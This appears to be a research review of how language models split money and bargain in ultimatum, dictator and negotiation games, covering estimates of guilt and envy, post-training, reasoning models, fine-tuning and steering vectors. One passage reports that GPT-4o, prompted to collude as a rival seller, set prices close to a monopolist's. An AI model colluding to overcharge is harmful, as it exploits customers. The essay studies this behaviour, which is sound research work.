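In the experiment itself, responders get 10 points for refusing, so they lose less by turning down a bad offer. The minimum acceptable offer is then (0.1 + envy) / (1 + 2 × envy), or 12.6% for GPT-4o and 19.7% for people. At 85/15, GPT-4o gives up only 5 points by refusing. According to the formula, accepting is worth 15 − 0.035 × 70 = 12.5 points, only slightly more than the 10 from refusing, so a little noise is enough to produce many refusals. GPT-4o's 46% refusal rate at this offer therefore doesn't show that it would turn down 15 dollars if the alternative were nothing.

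The human estimate predicts responses to the same offer poorly. With envy of 0.16, accepting 15 points is worth only 3.8, so a person with average envy should refuse, but 81% of people accepted. A single set of estimates for a whole population can describe individuals badly.

### Guilt or a fixed rule

GPT-4o's proposals alone are weak evidence of guilt, because it predicted that other players would reject uneven splits more often than it did. It accepted 92% of them but predicted that others would accept 63%. For the 80/20 split, it predicted 61%. At that rate, the uneven proposal would earn 0.61 × 80 + 0.39 × 10 = 52.7 points on average, against 50 for the even one. The same calculation favours the uneven split by no more than 3 points in three of the games and favours the even split in the other three. A selfish proposer who believed these predictions would therefore have little to gain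 from an uneven split. The predictions were too low, though. Real people accepted the 80/20 split 88% of the time, so proposing it to them would earn about 72 points on average.

The stronger evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, after the other player has cooperated, the model chooses between 45 points for each player and 90 for itself with 10 for the other. The game then ends, so the other player can't retaliate. GPT-4o chose the equal outcome 90% of the time, compared with 15% for people. Giving up 45 points to close a gap of 80 requires a guilt parameter above 45/80, or about 0.56, which fits the estimate of 0.61.

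Lu and colleagues treat the mismatch between GPT-4o's beliefs and its actions as a sign of inconsistent reasoning, which seems a little harsh. People tended to expect others to act as they did, but GPT-4o wasn't told who the other player was and had no particular reason to expect a copy of itself. The mismatch still matters for the estimates, which are calculated as if GPT-4o acted on its stated beliefs.

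A more serious problem is that GPT-4o's cooperation hardly changed when the payoffs did. It proposed the even split at least 92% of the time whether the alternative was 60/40 or 85/15, and raising the value of a point from 50 cents to 5,000 dollars made no difference. A player who weighed guilt against money should react to such changes unless the guilt was strong enough to outweigh the money every time. A model that followed a rule such as "cooperate when possible" would make much the same choices without weighing the two. Lu and colleagues suggest this possibility. They call their estimates "pseudo-true values", meaning the numbers that best fit the observed choices if the formula is right, and warn against treating them as the model's real preferences.

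In other dictator games, GPT-4o may have responded to the label or position of the options rather than to the money. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports an experiment with choices from a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which a dictator picks one of two splits, labelled "Left" and "Right". GPT-4o answered 1,000 times in each setting and strongly favoured "Right" in nearly every setting, while people's choices were much more balanced. Fitting guilt and envy parameters to such answers would give precise estimates of preferences the model might not have.

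People can also have more guilt than envy, so this alone does not set models apart. In Nunnari and Pozzi's later meta-analysis, envy was larger in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates, and the people in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment had more guilt than envy. Corazzini and colleagues call the pattern an inversion of the typical human one, which fits Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that guilt never exceeds envy but not these findings. GPT-4o is unusual because its guilt is high enough to make it share equally and its envy is close to zero.

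Estimates from simple choices may also fail to predict what a model does in a strategic game. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated how much three recent open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) cared about their own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. They made these estimates first from 15 sets of standard choice tasks and then from three games about shared resources and collective risks. They told the models exactly how the other player would behave, so mistaken beliefs about that player can't easily explain a difference between the two sets of estimates.

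The estimates from the choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played the games, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others. None of the three games was an ultimatum game, and the formula gave inequality a single weight instead of separating guilt from envy, so the result doesn't directly test the numbers for GPT-4o. It does suggest that someone choosing a model to bargain for them would learn more from how it responds to low offers than from how much it gives as a dictator.

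## Where the even split comes from: training, reasoning and internal features

Estimates of guilt and envy summarise how a model divides money but don't explain why. To look for causes, researchers have varied a model's training, its use of reasoning, the wording of the game or the activity inside the network, and checked whether the split changed. Their results also bear on whether a developer could make a model firm without making it generous.

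### Before and after post-training

Several researchers attribute models' generosity to post-training. Cook and colleagues argue that human raters reward answers that seem fair and agreeable, so a model may give up money to please the user. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that alignment training made their models too accommodating, and Lu and colleagues give a similar explanation for why GPT-4o tends to put other people first in dilemmas about self-driving cars. This is plausible, but none of them tested it by running the same game on a model before and after post-training.

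In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predict human play. The models did not play the games themselves. The researchers gave each model the rules of a game and the conversation up to the point where a person had to decide. They then measured how well the probabilities it assigned to answers such as "accept" and "reject" correlated with what people had done. The data include 1,788 decisions from a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round. If they run out of rounds, both get nothing, so the last round is an ultimatum game.

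In this bargaining game, the base model predicted people better in 75 of 79 usable pairs. The post-trained model predicted better in the first round, in 61 of 93 pairs, but the base model did better from the second round onwards, in 82 of 86. Post-trained models also did better on simple games that people played only once, where their predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model towards how people ought to behave, and away from the retaliation and grudges that develop as a game goes on.

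This conclusion doesn't clearly predict how a model will play a one-round ultimatum game, because people could disagree about "how people ought to behave" in one. A game theorist would recommend offering almost nothing and accepting almost anything, while a rater who cares about fairness would recommend offering half. Shapira and colleagues describe post-training as favouring fair and cooperative answers, but the shift they measured in one-shot games was towards equilibrium.

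Their measure is a correlation, so it also can't show whether post-training makes a model expect more refusals. The correlation would stay the same if the predicted chance of acceptance fell by 20 percentage points for every offer, but that drop would matter a great deal to a proposer. A model can also predict what people accept without playing that way itself.

Shapira and colleagues do describe how post-training could turn a common human answer into a nearly fixed one. A standard training method rewards the answers that raters like while keeping the model close to its starting point. In theory, the result is

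new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose a base model proposes an even split 60% of the time and a 70/30 split 40% of the time, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. If the reward for the even split is higher by 2β, training multiplies those odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the model now proposes an even split 92% of the time. In that case, human writing would supply the habit and post-training would remove most of the exceptions.

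Post-training doesn't necessarily make a model more generous. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares versions of the open model OLMo-3 in moral dilemmas where breaking a rule can bring an advantage. Preference optimization, a stage of post-training that teaches a model which answers raters prefer, raised the model's probability of choosing the advantageous option by 0.011. The effect is tiny and the dilemmas don't involve dividing money, but it is in the opposite direction from the usual account of post-training.

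A direct test of where the even split comes from would be to give a base model a dictator game as text to complete, measure the probability of each amount, and repeat this after each stage of post-training. OLMo 2, which gave away just over half in Cook and colleagues' experiment, would be a good candidate because its developer publishes checkpoints from its training.

### Reasoning models

Lu and colleagues also ran their ultimatum games on o3-mini and o4-mini, two small reasoning models from OpenAI, which behaved like players with neither guilt nor envy. o3-mini proposed the even split 2% of the time and o4-mini 1%, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. As responders, both accepted every uneven offer, even 15 points out of 100. They also almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

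Some of the difference between these models and GPT-4o may come from their predictions of how others would respond. GPT-4o had underestimated how often people accept uneven offers, but the reasoning models predicted acceptance rates of 93 to 95%, close to the actual 91%. At those rates an uneven proposal is clearly profitable, so a model would pass it up only if it placed a high weight on equality.

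*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) explores the idea that models share by habit and turn selfish when they calculate. Comparing o3-mini with GPT-4o is only a rough test of this idea because the two models differ in much more than reasoning. Cook and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing Microsoft's standard Phi 4 alongside two versions with extra training in reasoning. In dictator games where the models advised a player or played in the first person, standard Phi 4 gave away just over half the money, and the reasoning versions gave roughly 20 percentage points less. When the prompt described the game in the third person, all three gave between 44 and 47%. For Phi 4, reasoning training therefore reduced giving under some wordings, but the amount stayed far above zero.

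Better arithmetic probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Cook and colleagues also had the models search for a job, and the reasoning versions of Phi 4 were worse than the standard version at rejecting wages below their unemployment benefit.

Not all reasoning models play selfishly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, still gave away about a fifth of the money as a dictator in Polachek and colleagues' experiment. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that, in repeated games where players choose whether to cooperate, reasoning models responded more strongly to the other player's strategy than models without reasoning did. In a harmony game, where cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does, only the reasoning models cooperated every time.

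That pattern suggests reasoning makes models follow the payoffs more closely. In a one-round sharing game, that means keeping the money and accepting any offer. The same models might bargain harder in a repeated game, where refusing one offer can raise the next.

### Two agents trained on a different game

Lu and colleagues first tried to change GPT-4o's behaviour with a system prompt that described it as either purely self-interested or balancing self-interest against the principle of acting as you would want everyone to act. It cooperated at high rates under both descriptions. They then trained it further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning) to produce a "rational" agent and a "moral" one.

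Each agent learned from 400 examples of prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. None involved dividing a sum or refusing an offer. The answers in the rational agent's examples maximise its own expected points. Those in the moral agent's examples give equal weight to its expected points and to what it would earn against a copy of itself (a moral weight of 0.5). Neither formula includes guilt or envy. To calculate expected points, Lu and colleagues assumed that the other player cooperates as often as people do: 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after the agent has cooperated and 11% after it has not.

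Every example writes out the calculation. In one, two cooperators get 81 points each and two non-cooperators get 38 each, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 34. A rational second mover prefers 90 to 81 and 38 to 34, so it never cooperates. The first mover compares

cooperating: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

not cooperating: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

and therefore cooperates. The correct answer for a selfish player in this example is to be kind when moving first and unkind when moving second.

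After training, both agents proposed the even split every time in the ultimatum games. The table shows how often they accepted the uneven split. Lu and colleagues ran the games with and without a description of the agent's identity in the prompt.

| Uneven split | Rational | Rational, no identity | Moral | Moral, no identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 96% |
| 65/35 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 90% |
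| 70/30 | 96% | 100% | 66% | 82% |
| 75/25 | 24% | 54% | 60% | 84% |
| 80/20 | 14% | 4% | 26% | 88% |
| 85/15 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 78% |
| Average | 56% | 60% | 49% | 86% |

These refusals contradict the theory behind the training. Refusing leaves the responder with 10 points and the worst offer is 15, so a selfish player accepts all six offers. The moral player should accept them too, because a player with a moral weight but no envy has no reason to refuse. Lu and colleagues predict this too when they write that a player with purely Kantian morals, their term for the moral type, accepts any offer. Yet they describe the moral agent's behaviour as consistent with Kantian reasoning and its 49% acceptance rate as moderately high.

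The rational agent's even proposals are easier to explain, because they could come from underestimating how often people accept uneven offers. With the identity description in the prompt, the rational agent predicted that others would accept between 31 and 50% of uneven offers, depending on the split, and the moral agent predicted between 5 and 69%. Real people accepted 81 to 96%. If only 31% of people accepted the 85/15 split, as the rational agent predicted, proposing it would earn 0.31 × 85 + 0.69 × 10 = 33 points on average, compared with 50 from an even split. Under either agent's predictions, every uneven split would earn less than an even one, so a selfish player with those beliefs would propose half. Such beliefs can't explain the moral agent's even splits when the prompt leaves out its identity. It then predicted acceptance rates of 71 to 86%, which make the uneven split more profitable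 in all six games, but it still always proposed half.

The rational agent may have learned a simpler rule than intended, which was to cooperate when moving first and never when moving second. It did this in every prisoner's dilemma, even when its stated beliefs didn't justify cooperating first. Lu and colleagues suspect that too many training examples rewarded cooperating first. The agent may have applied the same rule in the ultimatum game, where cooperating means offering an even split as first mover and accepting the offer as second mover. That would explain the even proposals and some of the refusals, but not the sharp change between offers of 30% and 25%.

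The training changed which offers the model accepts but not what it proposes. Before training, GPT-4o accepted nearly every offer of 20% or more. The rational agent refused most offers of 25% or less, so a proposer who knew this would have to offer it about 30%. The moral agent's refusals help it less reliably in bargaining because they depend heavily on the prompt. Removing the description of the agent's identity from the prompt raised its acceptance of the 85/15 split from 2% to 78%.

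The two agents also give reason for caution about envy estimates. Lu and colleagues fitted the usual formula to each agent's choices in all 18 of their games and estimated envy at −0.03 for the rational agent and −0.01 for the moral one. A player with either value would accept every offer in the table.

On standard safety tests, the fine-tuned model resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards better than the original did, and it was less likely to refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. The original model's tendency to cooperate with the other player, which can produce an even split in one game, can also lead it to overcharge customers in another. When Lu and colleagues had models set prices as rival sellers, with prompts that implicitly encouraged collusion, unmodified GPT-4o charged the most, close to what a monopolist would.

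### Disguising the dictator game

Cook and colleagues tried to change how models split the money through "prompt masking", which changes the game's story but keeps its arithmetic. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth 100,000 dollars and can offer to sell it to a bank at a discount. The trader loses the discount if the bank accepts, and closes the position at full value if the bank refuses. A selfish trader therefore does best by offering no discount, just as a selfish player in their dictator game does best by offering nothing.

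Models generally moved towards offering nothing as the story became more anonymous and less obviously about sharing. Llama 4 Scout, which had given away nearly half as a player in the original game, offered no discount. Cook and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and concluded that masking the game works partly because it leads a model to rely less on what it knows about dictator games.

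The disguise may also work because it changes what the offer means. Most people who would share a windfall with a stranger wouldn't give a bank a discount for no reason, even though their generosity to the stranger isn't simply memorized. So the result doesn't show that the models' generosity is only memory, but it suggests that a model that splits 100 dollars evenly in a laboratory game could be much less generous in a commercial negotiation.

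The researchers also steered four models with control vectors. They wrote pairs of prompts about the currency trade that differed in only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" versus "a fair and equitable agent". The difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts gives a direction, and adding a multiple of that direction while the model runs should push it towards one description or the other.

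The vectors had little effect in the currency trade but moved gifts considerably in the ordinary dictator game, towards zero when applied one way and towards half when applied the other way. Even Gemma 3, which had always given nothing, moved towards an even split under extreme steering. The vectors came from a story about currency, so their effect on sharing can't depend entirely on the familiar wording of the dictator game. But the experiment had no responder who could lose money by refusing, so it didn't test firmness.

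### Features that move both offers and minimums

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Shuhuai Zhang and colleagues looked for what inside Llama 3.1 8B produces its gifts, then tested their findings in the ultimatum game. They measured a gift by averaging the valid amounts among the model's ten most likely next words, weighted by probability. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% of 100 dollars, almost as much as the 49.1% it gave when the word "generous" was added to the system prompt. Adding "selfish" instead lowered the gift to 22.1%.

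Zhang and colleagues then looked for what differs inside the model between the generous and selfish prompts. A language model processes text in layers, and the activity in each layer is a long list of numbers that mixes many signals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of separate patterns, called features, with only a few active at once. The researchers scored each feature by how closely its pattern matched the difference between the two prompts. They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts that, for example, used different sums or replaced "selfish" with "egoistic". They kept only features that were among the strongest in all nine pairs and always pointed the same way, then took the top 2,048, or 0.024% of the total.

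To see what else these features do, the researchers checked which ones were active on ordinary test questions. One group of 328 was relatively more active on questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics, and another group of 327 on questions about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions.

They then used activation patching to test whether the features affect the gift. They ran the generous prompt but overwrote the reasoning-related features with the values those features had under the selfish prompt. The average gift fell by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Overwriting the other group lowered it by 1.0 point, and overwriting a random set of the remaining features by 0.6.

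In Llama 3.1 8B, the features that promote words such as "split" and "equal" were mostly in the reasoning-related group, while features that promote words such as "zero" and "minimal" were in both groups. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models give spontaneously and turn greedy when they calculate. However, the labels are loose. A feature counted as a fairness feature if any of its ten most promoted words appeared on a list that includes "half", "50" and "middle". One of the paper's examples mainly promotes "intermediate" and "middle", which could reflect a habit of choosing the midpoint just as easily as a concern for fairness.

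Patching needs a second prompt to copy from, so Zhang and colleagues also built a steering vector. For each feature in the two groups, they took the difference in its activity between the generous and selfish prompts, multiplied it by the feature's pattern, and added the results together. While the model answers a neutral prompt, they change its activity to

new activity = old activity + α × steering vector

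A positive α pushes the model towards the generous prompt, and a negative α pushes it towards the selfish one. As α increased, gifts in the dictator game rose steadily from near zero towards half the money.

The same vector, built entirely from dictator games, also changed the model's choices in both roles of the ultimatum game. With α = 1, the model offered more as a proposer and named a higher minimum acceptable offer as a responder. Both amounts fell with α = −1. The paper shows these shifts as curves without stating averages, but it gives averages for a trust game, in which the model sends money to a partner who may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1.

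Generosity can't explain the higher minimum, because a responder who demands more wants more money for itself. A preference for equality would explain both changes. In the formula, this would mean that the vector raises guilt and envy together. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people who give half also refuse low offers, and this small model seems to link the two behaviors in a similar way.

Another possibility is that the vector simply pushes any answer about dividing 100 dollars towards 50. Zhang and colleagues checked for a general effect on numbers with three short puzzles, and steering hardly changed the answers. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which leaves less room to drift towards 50 than an open question does. A better check is to use dictator games in which the recipient gets either four dollars or 25 cents for each dollar given. A dictator who wants equal earnings gives 20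 dollars in the first game and 80 in the second. Positive steering raised gifts in these games too, but a rise alone doesn't show that the model was moving towards equal earnings.

### Whether a model can be firm without being generous

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, by Jiayue Gaveal Fan and colleagues, studies firmness directly by steering Llama 3.3 70B as a responder. Without steering, the model began to accept offers once they exceeded about 30 tokens out of 100. This threshold is well above the 10% minimum the model stated on average in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, so its stated minimum may be lower than the smallest offer it would accept.

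Fan and colleagues collected examples of the model accepting and refusing offers, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's choice from its internal activity. The probe gives a direction in that activity, much like a control vector. By adding more or less of it, they could set the lowest offer the model would accept at targets between 30 and 60 tokens. They could also move this cutoff between roughly 10 and 40 tokens by putting six worked examples before the question and varying how many ended in acceptance.

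In this experiment, Fan and colleagues label accepting an offer "altruism". Accepting does benefit the proposer, but a selfish responder also accepts in order to get the money, so acceptance alone doesn't distinguish the two motives. Their "altruistic" direction makes the model accept lower offers, while Zhang and colleagues' "generous" direction makes it demand higher ones. A developer who relied only on these labels could easily weaken a model that was supposed to hold out for a better offer.

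When a self-interested opponent knows the lowest offer a bargainer will accept, the bargainer does best with some envy and no guilt. None of these interventions produced that combination. The small reasoning models kept the money but also accepted any offer. Lu and colleagues' agents refused low offers, but they gave away half when they were dividing the money. Zhang and colleagues' vector raised or lowered envy and guilt together.

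Training might still produce a model that makes low offers but refuses to accept them. Lu and colleagues' training raised the minimum offer the rational agent would accept while its proposals stayed at half, so the two can change separately, even if nobody intended it. Their training examples contained no ultimatum games. Examples of both roles, with the proposer making low offers and the responder refusing them, would be a more obvious way to teach a model to treat the roles differently.

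Steering may be able to adjust generosity and firmness independently even if they are not separate inside the model. Whoever runs the model knows which role it is playing, and could use a negative α to lower its offers when it proposes and a positive α to raise the minimum it accepts when it responds. This would be simple in a one-round game with fixed roles, but harder in a negotiation where a single message refuses one offer and makes another, because the same α would affect both.

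Fan and colleagues' probe could help there if it changes only refusals. They tested it only on responders, so it still needs to be applied to the same model as a proposer. If the model's offers stayed the same, a developer could make it firmer without also making it more generous. If its offers rose too, firmness and generosity would be linked in a much larger model than Llama 3.1 8B, and by a direction derived from refusals instead of gifts.

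## Even-splitting models against self-interested opponents

In ultimatum games against greedy opponents, large recent models told to be fair usually got half the money, while a small one got about a quarter. These results are less reassuring than they look because the greedy players gave in just before a refusal would have cost any money.

### Five rounds to divide ten dollars

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 ultimatum games in which a model played against a copy of itself. The proposer had up to five rounds to get a split of 10 dollars accepted, and both players got nothing if the responder refused the fifth offer. Persona prompts made each player greedy, fair or selfless, which gives nine pairings. Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, played each pairing ten times under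 each of five reasoning instructions.

Yadav and colleagues compared the results with norms based loosely on human experiments. Under these norms, a greedy proposer keeps at least 70% and a greedy responder gets at least 60%. Fair players split evenly. A selfless proposer keeps at most 30%, and a selfless responder takes at most 40%.

Two fair players always reached a deal, almost always an even split on the first offer. Greedy and selfless players only partly followed their norms. Greedy proposers chose a greedy opening in 896 of 899 games but ended up with only 60 to 64% of the money on average. Selfless responders still received an average of 44% from offers they accepted but labelled unfavourable. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to cooperate keeps them from fully acting out extreme roles, but they didn't test any base models.

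The greedy proposers' shares have a simpler explanation. The 70% norm is for an opening demand, and the 60 to 64% is what they had when bargaining ended. Even a greedy proposer may settle for less than it first demanded if its opponent keeps refusing its offers.

A smaller follow-up with four newer models supports this explanation. The table shows the share of the money each kind of responder got from a greedy proposer when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. Each figure comes from ten games.

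| Model | Fair responder | Greedy responder | Selfless responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 53% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26% | 14% | 30% |

The only failed deals in these games were GPT-5.4 nano's, two with greedy responders and one with a selfless one.

In every game against a fair responder, the greedy Opus offered an even split only in the fifth round, after four refusals. The refused offers averaged about 25%. Yadav and colleagues describe this Opus as proposing an even split and count that as a failure to be greedy, but by their own scores its opening demands met the 70% norm. Against a selfless responder, it got about 90% in the first round, so refusing raised the fair responder's share by about 40 percentage points.

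This is fairly direct evidence that a model can earn more by refusing offers. The proposer could discover the responder's minimum over several rounds, so it didn't need that information beforehand. But the extra money came from refusing rather than from fairness itself, because greedy responders did as well as fair ones in the three larger models.

GPT-5.4 nano was much less firm. Its fair responder settled after about three rounds, for 26% on average. Its average rose to 44% when the prompt told both players to write out their own and each other's beliefs, desires and intentions before acting. Each condition had only ten games, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

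Proposers told to be fair didn't simply hand the money to greedy responders, but the two sides often failed to agree and got nothing. In the main experiment, with no reasoning instructions, three of the six models reached a deal in 30% of these games or fewer. The other three always reached a deal, and their proposers kept between 43% and 51% of the money.

All of this concerns models prompted to be fair. GPT-4o splits evenly without such a prompt, but its stated minimum acceptable offer is only 1 dollar out of 100, so it might not be as firm.

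### When each refusal costs money

The $10 in Yadav and colleagues' game doesn't shrink between rounds, so the responder loses nothing by refusing the first four offers. Even a selfish responder would refuse 25% in the first round if it expected a better offer later. Only the fifth round is an ordinary ultimatum game, and a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing then if it expected the responder to accept anything. The greedy Opus offered half instead, so its fair opponent never had to choose between a low offer and no money.

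In an older experiment, Sreedhar and Chilton (2024, *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play five rounds of the ultimatum game using greedy and fair personas. Each round had a new dollar to divide, and refusing an offer forfeited money. In one version, a single model wrote both players' strategies and moves. In the other, two separate agents played without seeing each other's persona. The researchers scored the games on whether they resembled human play, not on how much the players earned. With GPT-4, 87.5% of the games between separate agents met their criteria, compared with 50% of those written by a single model.

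The strategies the models wrote before playing are more informative about bargaining. One fair responder planned to refuse anything below 40 cents but consider lowering its minimum to 30 if no offer had reached 40 by the final round. One greedy proposer planned to start at 10 cents and raise its offer after each refusal, perhaps by 5 cents.

If these two strategies had met, the proposer would have offered 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 cents, and the responder would have accepted only the last offer. The responder would have earned 30 cents over the whole game, compared with 50 cents if it had accepted 10 cents every time. Its refusals would have cost the proposer far more, leaving it with 70 cents instead of $4.50. To benefit from refusing, the responder would have needed more rounds or a proposer that learned faster.

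Sreedhar and Chilton expected responders to lower their minimum if low offers continued, and possibly to abandon it by the fifth round, because people do. One greedy responder planned to refuse offers below 40 cents at first, gradually become more flexible, and accept any positive amount at the end. A model that imitates people well may therefore also give in as they do, and an opponent who expected this could keep making low offers until it did.

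### Bargaining with counteroffers

A responder that can make counteroffers can seek a better deal instead of just refusing. In *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models bargained over 100 units on the NegotiationArena platform, where either player could propose a split. The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each played every other model 30 times in each role, for 360 games in English. No model was prompted to be greedy or fair, so any advantage came from the models themselves and from moving first.

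The first player earned 62.1 units on average and the second 36.2. The second player accepted a deal in 93% of games. The two averages add up to about 98, so the players lost very little of the money to failed deals, and the first player must have accepted a counteroffer in some games.

The first player's opening offer averaged 43.3%, so second players ended up with about 7 units less than their opponents had first offered. Failed deals are too rare to explain most of this drop. Some second players may have rejected a decent offer and later accepted a worse one, though Sinha and colleagues don't discuss the drop. Being able to respond to offers evidently didn't protect second players from a first player who wanted more than half.

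GPT-4o was an exception. It was comparatively hard to beat as the second player but won less often than GPT-3.5 when it moved first. The earlier GPT-4 had also become choosier when Bianchi and colleagues allowed a counterproposal.

The language of the negotiation also affected how often the models agreed. When the models were prompted to bargain in Gujarati, Hindi or Punjabi, the second player accepted in 84 to 88% of games, and negotiations took longer. In Punjabi, the opening offer fell to 38%. But the first player's earnings did not differ significantly from those in English.

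The same models also played a game in which a seller and a buyer divide a surplus of 20 units, the difference between the lowest price the seller can accept and the highest the buyer can pay. As the seller in the English games, GPT-4o captured between 19.1 and 20.0 units, while GPT-3.5 captured less than 1. GPT-4o gives away half the money in many dictator games, but it kept nearly everything when the division took the form of a sale. This fits Cook and colleagues' finding that models become less generous when the dictator game is disguised as a currency trade.

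### A proposer trained for profit

A greedy persona may be a weak test, because it is still the same model following an instruction. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained a proposer, using the money it earned as the reward. Both players started as Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and only the proposer changed. The responder could accept, refuse or make a counteroffer.

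Each round of training had three steps:

1. The proposer held 400 conversations with the responder, and the researchers recorded what each one earned.
2. A second model learned to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a given message would eventually earn the proposer.
3. Reinforcement learning made the proposer more likely to write messages with high predicted earnings.

After four rounds, the proposer had learned from complete negotiations without anyone telling it which tactics to use. Its score for a deal was

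score = 0.9^(turns − 1) × (proposer's share / half the pool)

and a failed deal scored zero. An even split on the first turn would score 1, and taking the whole pool on the first turn would score 2. The factor of 0.9 makes each extra turn cost a tenth of the remaining value.

On test games, the average score rose from 0.80 before training to 0.99 afterwards. The share of training conversations that ended in agreement rose from 94 to 99%. It is tempting to read a score of 0.99 as an even split, but the score mixes the proposer's share with the time taken to agree. Ignoring the few failures, it would correspond to

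one turn: 0.99 / 2 = 49.5% of the pool

three turns: 0.99 / 0.9² / 2 = 61%

five turns: 0.99 / 0.9⁴ / 2 = 75%

By the end of training, conversations in most of the study's six negotiation games averaged three to five turns. The proposer was probably taking well over half if every message counts as a turn, but its share could be much closer to half if only its own messages count. Jiang and colleagues report that the score without the time penalty also rose, so the gain didn't come only from speed, but they show the size of that rise only on a graph.

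The results also don't show whether the threat of refusal held the proposer back. Outright failures became rare, and the score stayed at about half of its maximum. The responder may have been unwilling to accept much less, and the proposer may have learned to stop short of that point. Or the proposer may have rarely tried asking for more. It learned only from offers it made, so if it seldom asked for 90%, it had little chance to find out whether 90% would work. The time penalty also favoured an offer that the responder would accept at once over a greedier one that needed discussion. Every conversation also opened with a scripted message from the proposer that asked, "What do you think would be a fair split?"

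Training the same proposer against firm and soft responders would separate these two explanations. Coletta and colleagues did this with their simple program, but Jiang and colleagues used only one responder, and their test games drew on the same 15 combinations of pool size and round limit as the training games.

Their price negotiation shows the effect of training on sharing more clearly. A seller trained in the same way split the difference with the buyer in 9% of conversations, down from 31% before training. It also made fewer concessions, 1.15 per conversation instead of 1.69, while reaching more agreements. Rewarding a model for the money it makes can apparently weaken its habit of sharing quickly, at least in a small model facing one familiar opponent.

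### Concessions in a trading game

The even split is obvious in an ultimatum game, but real bargainers often don't know what a deal is worth to the other side. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied bargaining under this uncertainty in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, using groups of three players who traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and 1 dollar. The players took turns proposing trades, three times each, and the other two could accept or refuse each proposal.

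Every useful trade creates a surplus for two players to divide. Suppose Ann values a blue chip at 90 cents, Ben values it at 20, and both value a green chip at 50. If Ann gives Ben two green chips for two blue ones, she gains 80 cents and he gains 60. If she gives three green chips instead, she gains 30 cents and he gains $1.10. If she gives four, she loses 20 cents. Trading one for one divides the gain equally only for certain chip values, even though it looks fair to both players.

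People mostly proposed roughly one-for-one trades. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more chips than they asked for, occasionally as many as five for one, and their proposals more often left them worse off. Other models of the same kind readily accepted these offers. The third kind of player, a Bayesian agent written for this game, assigned probabilities to the other players' values, updated them after each acceptance or refusal, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. It usually asked for more chips than it offered, and the other agents often refused.

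Despite those refusals, groups of Bayesian agents earned the most, 74 to 80% of the largest possible total gain. Groups of people and GPT-4o agents earned between 54 and 69%, and Gemini earned 42 to 45%. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o earned 62% and people earned 59%. GPT-4o's totals were close to people's, but totals alone may not show whether it bargains as well as they do.

Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o trade only with other copies of GPT-4o, never with people or Bayesian agents, so the group totals don't show how it would do against a self-interested opponent. When GPT-4o makes an overly generous offer to another GPT-4o, the money stays in the group, whereas a greedier opponent would keep it. Qian and colleagues warn that such opponents could exploit the models' concessions. That seems likely, but their experiment didn't test it, and the models date from 2024.

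The Bayesian agents accepted any trade that earned them money and refused only those that didn't, so they behaved like responders with no envy. Their success therefore isn't evidence that a preference for fairness helps a bargainer, either. Their refusals helped because each one gave the proposer information about the other players' values, and there were up to nine proposals in which to use it. A proposer risks little by asking for a lot when a refusal only ends a turn, but in a one-round ultimatum game the same request could leave the proposer with nothing.

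### Repeated offers, arguments and deadlines

Refusing low offers earns a model money only if it keeps to its minimum under pressure from the opponent. The five-round games come closest to testing this with repeated low offers. In those games, the three larger models didn't give in just because an opponent asked several times.

A deadline can make a fair model accept an uneven split. In some of Yadav and colleagues' games, a selfless Opus offered a fair Opus the entire 10 dollars. The fair Opus refused for three or four rounds on average, presumably because the division wasn't even, then accepted all 10 dollars when refusing again would have left it with nothing.

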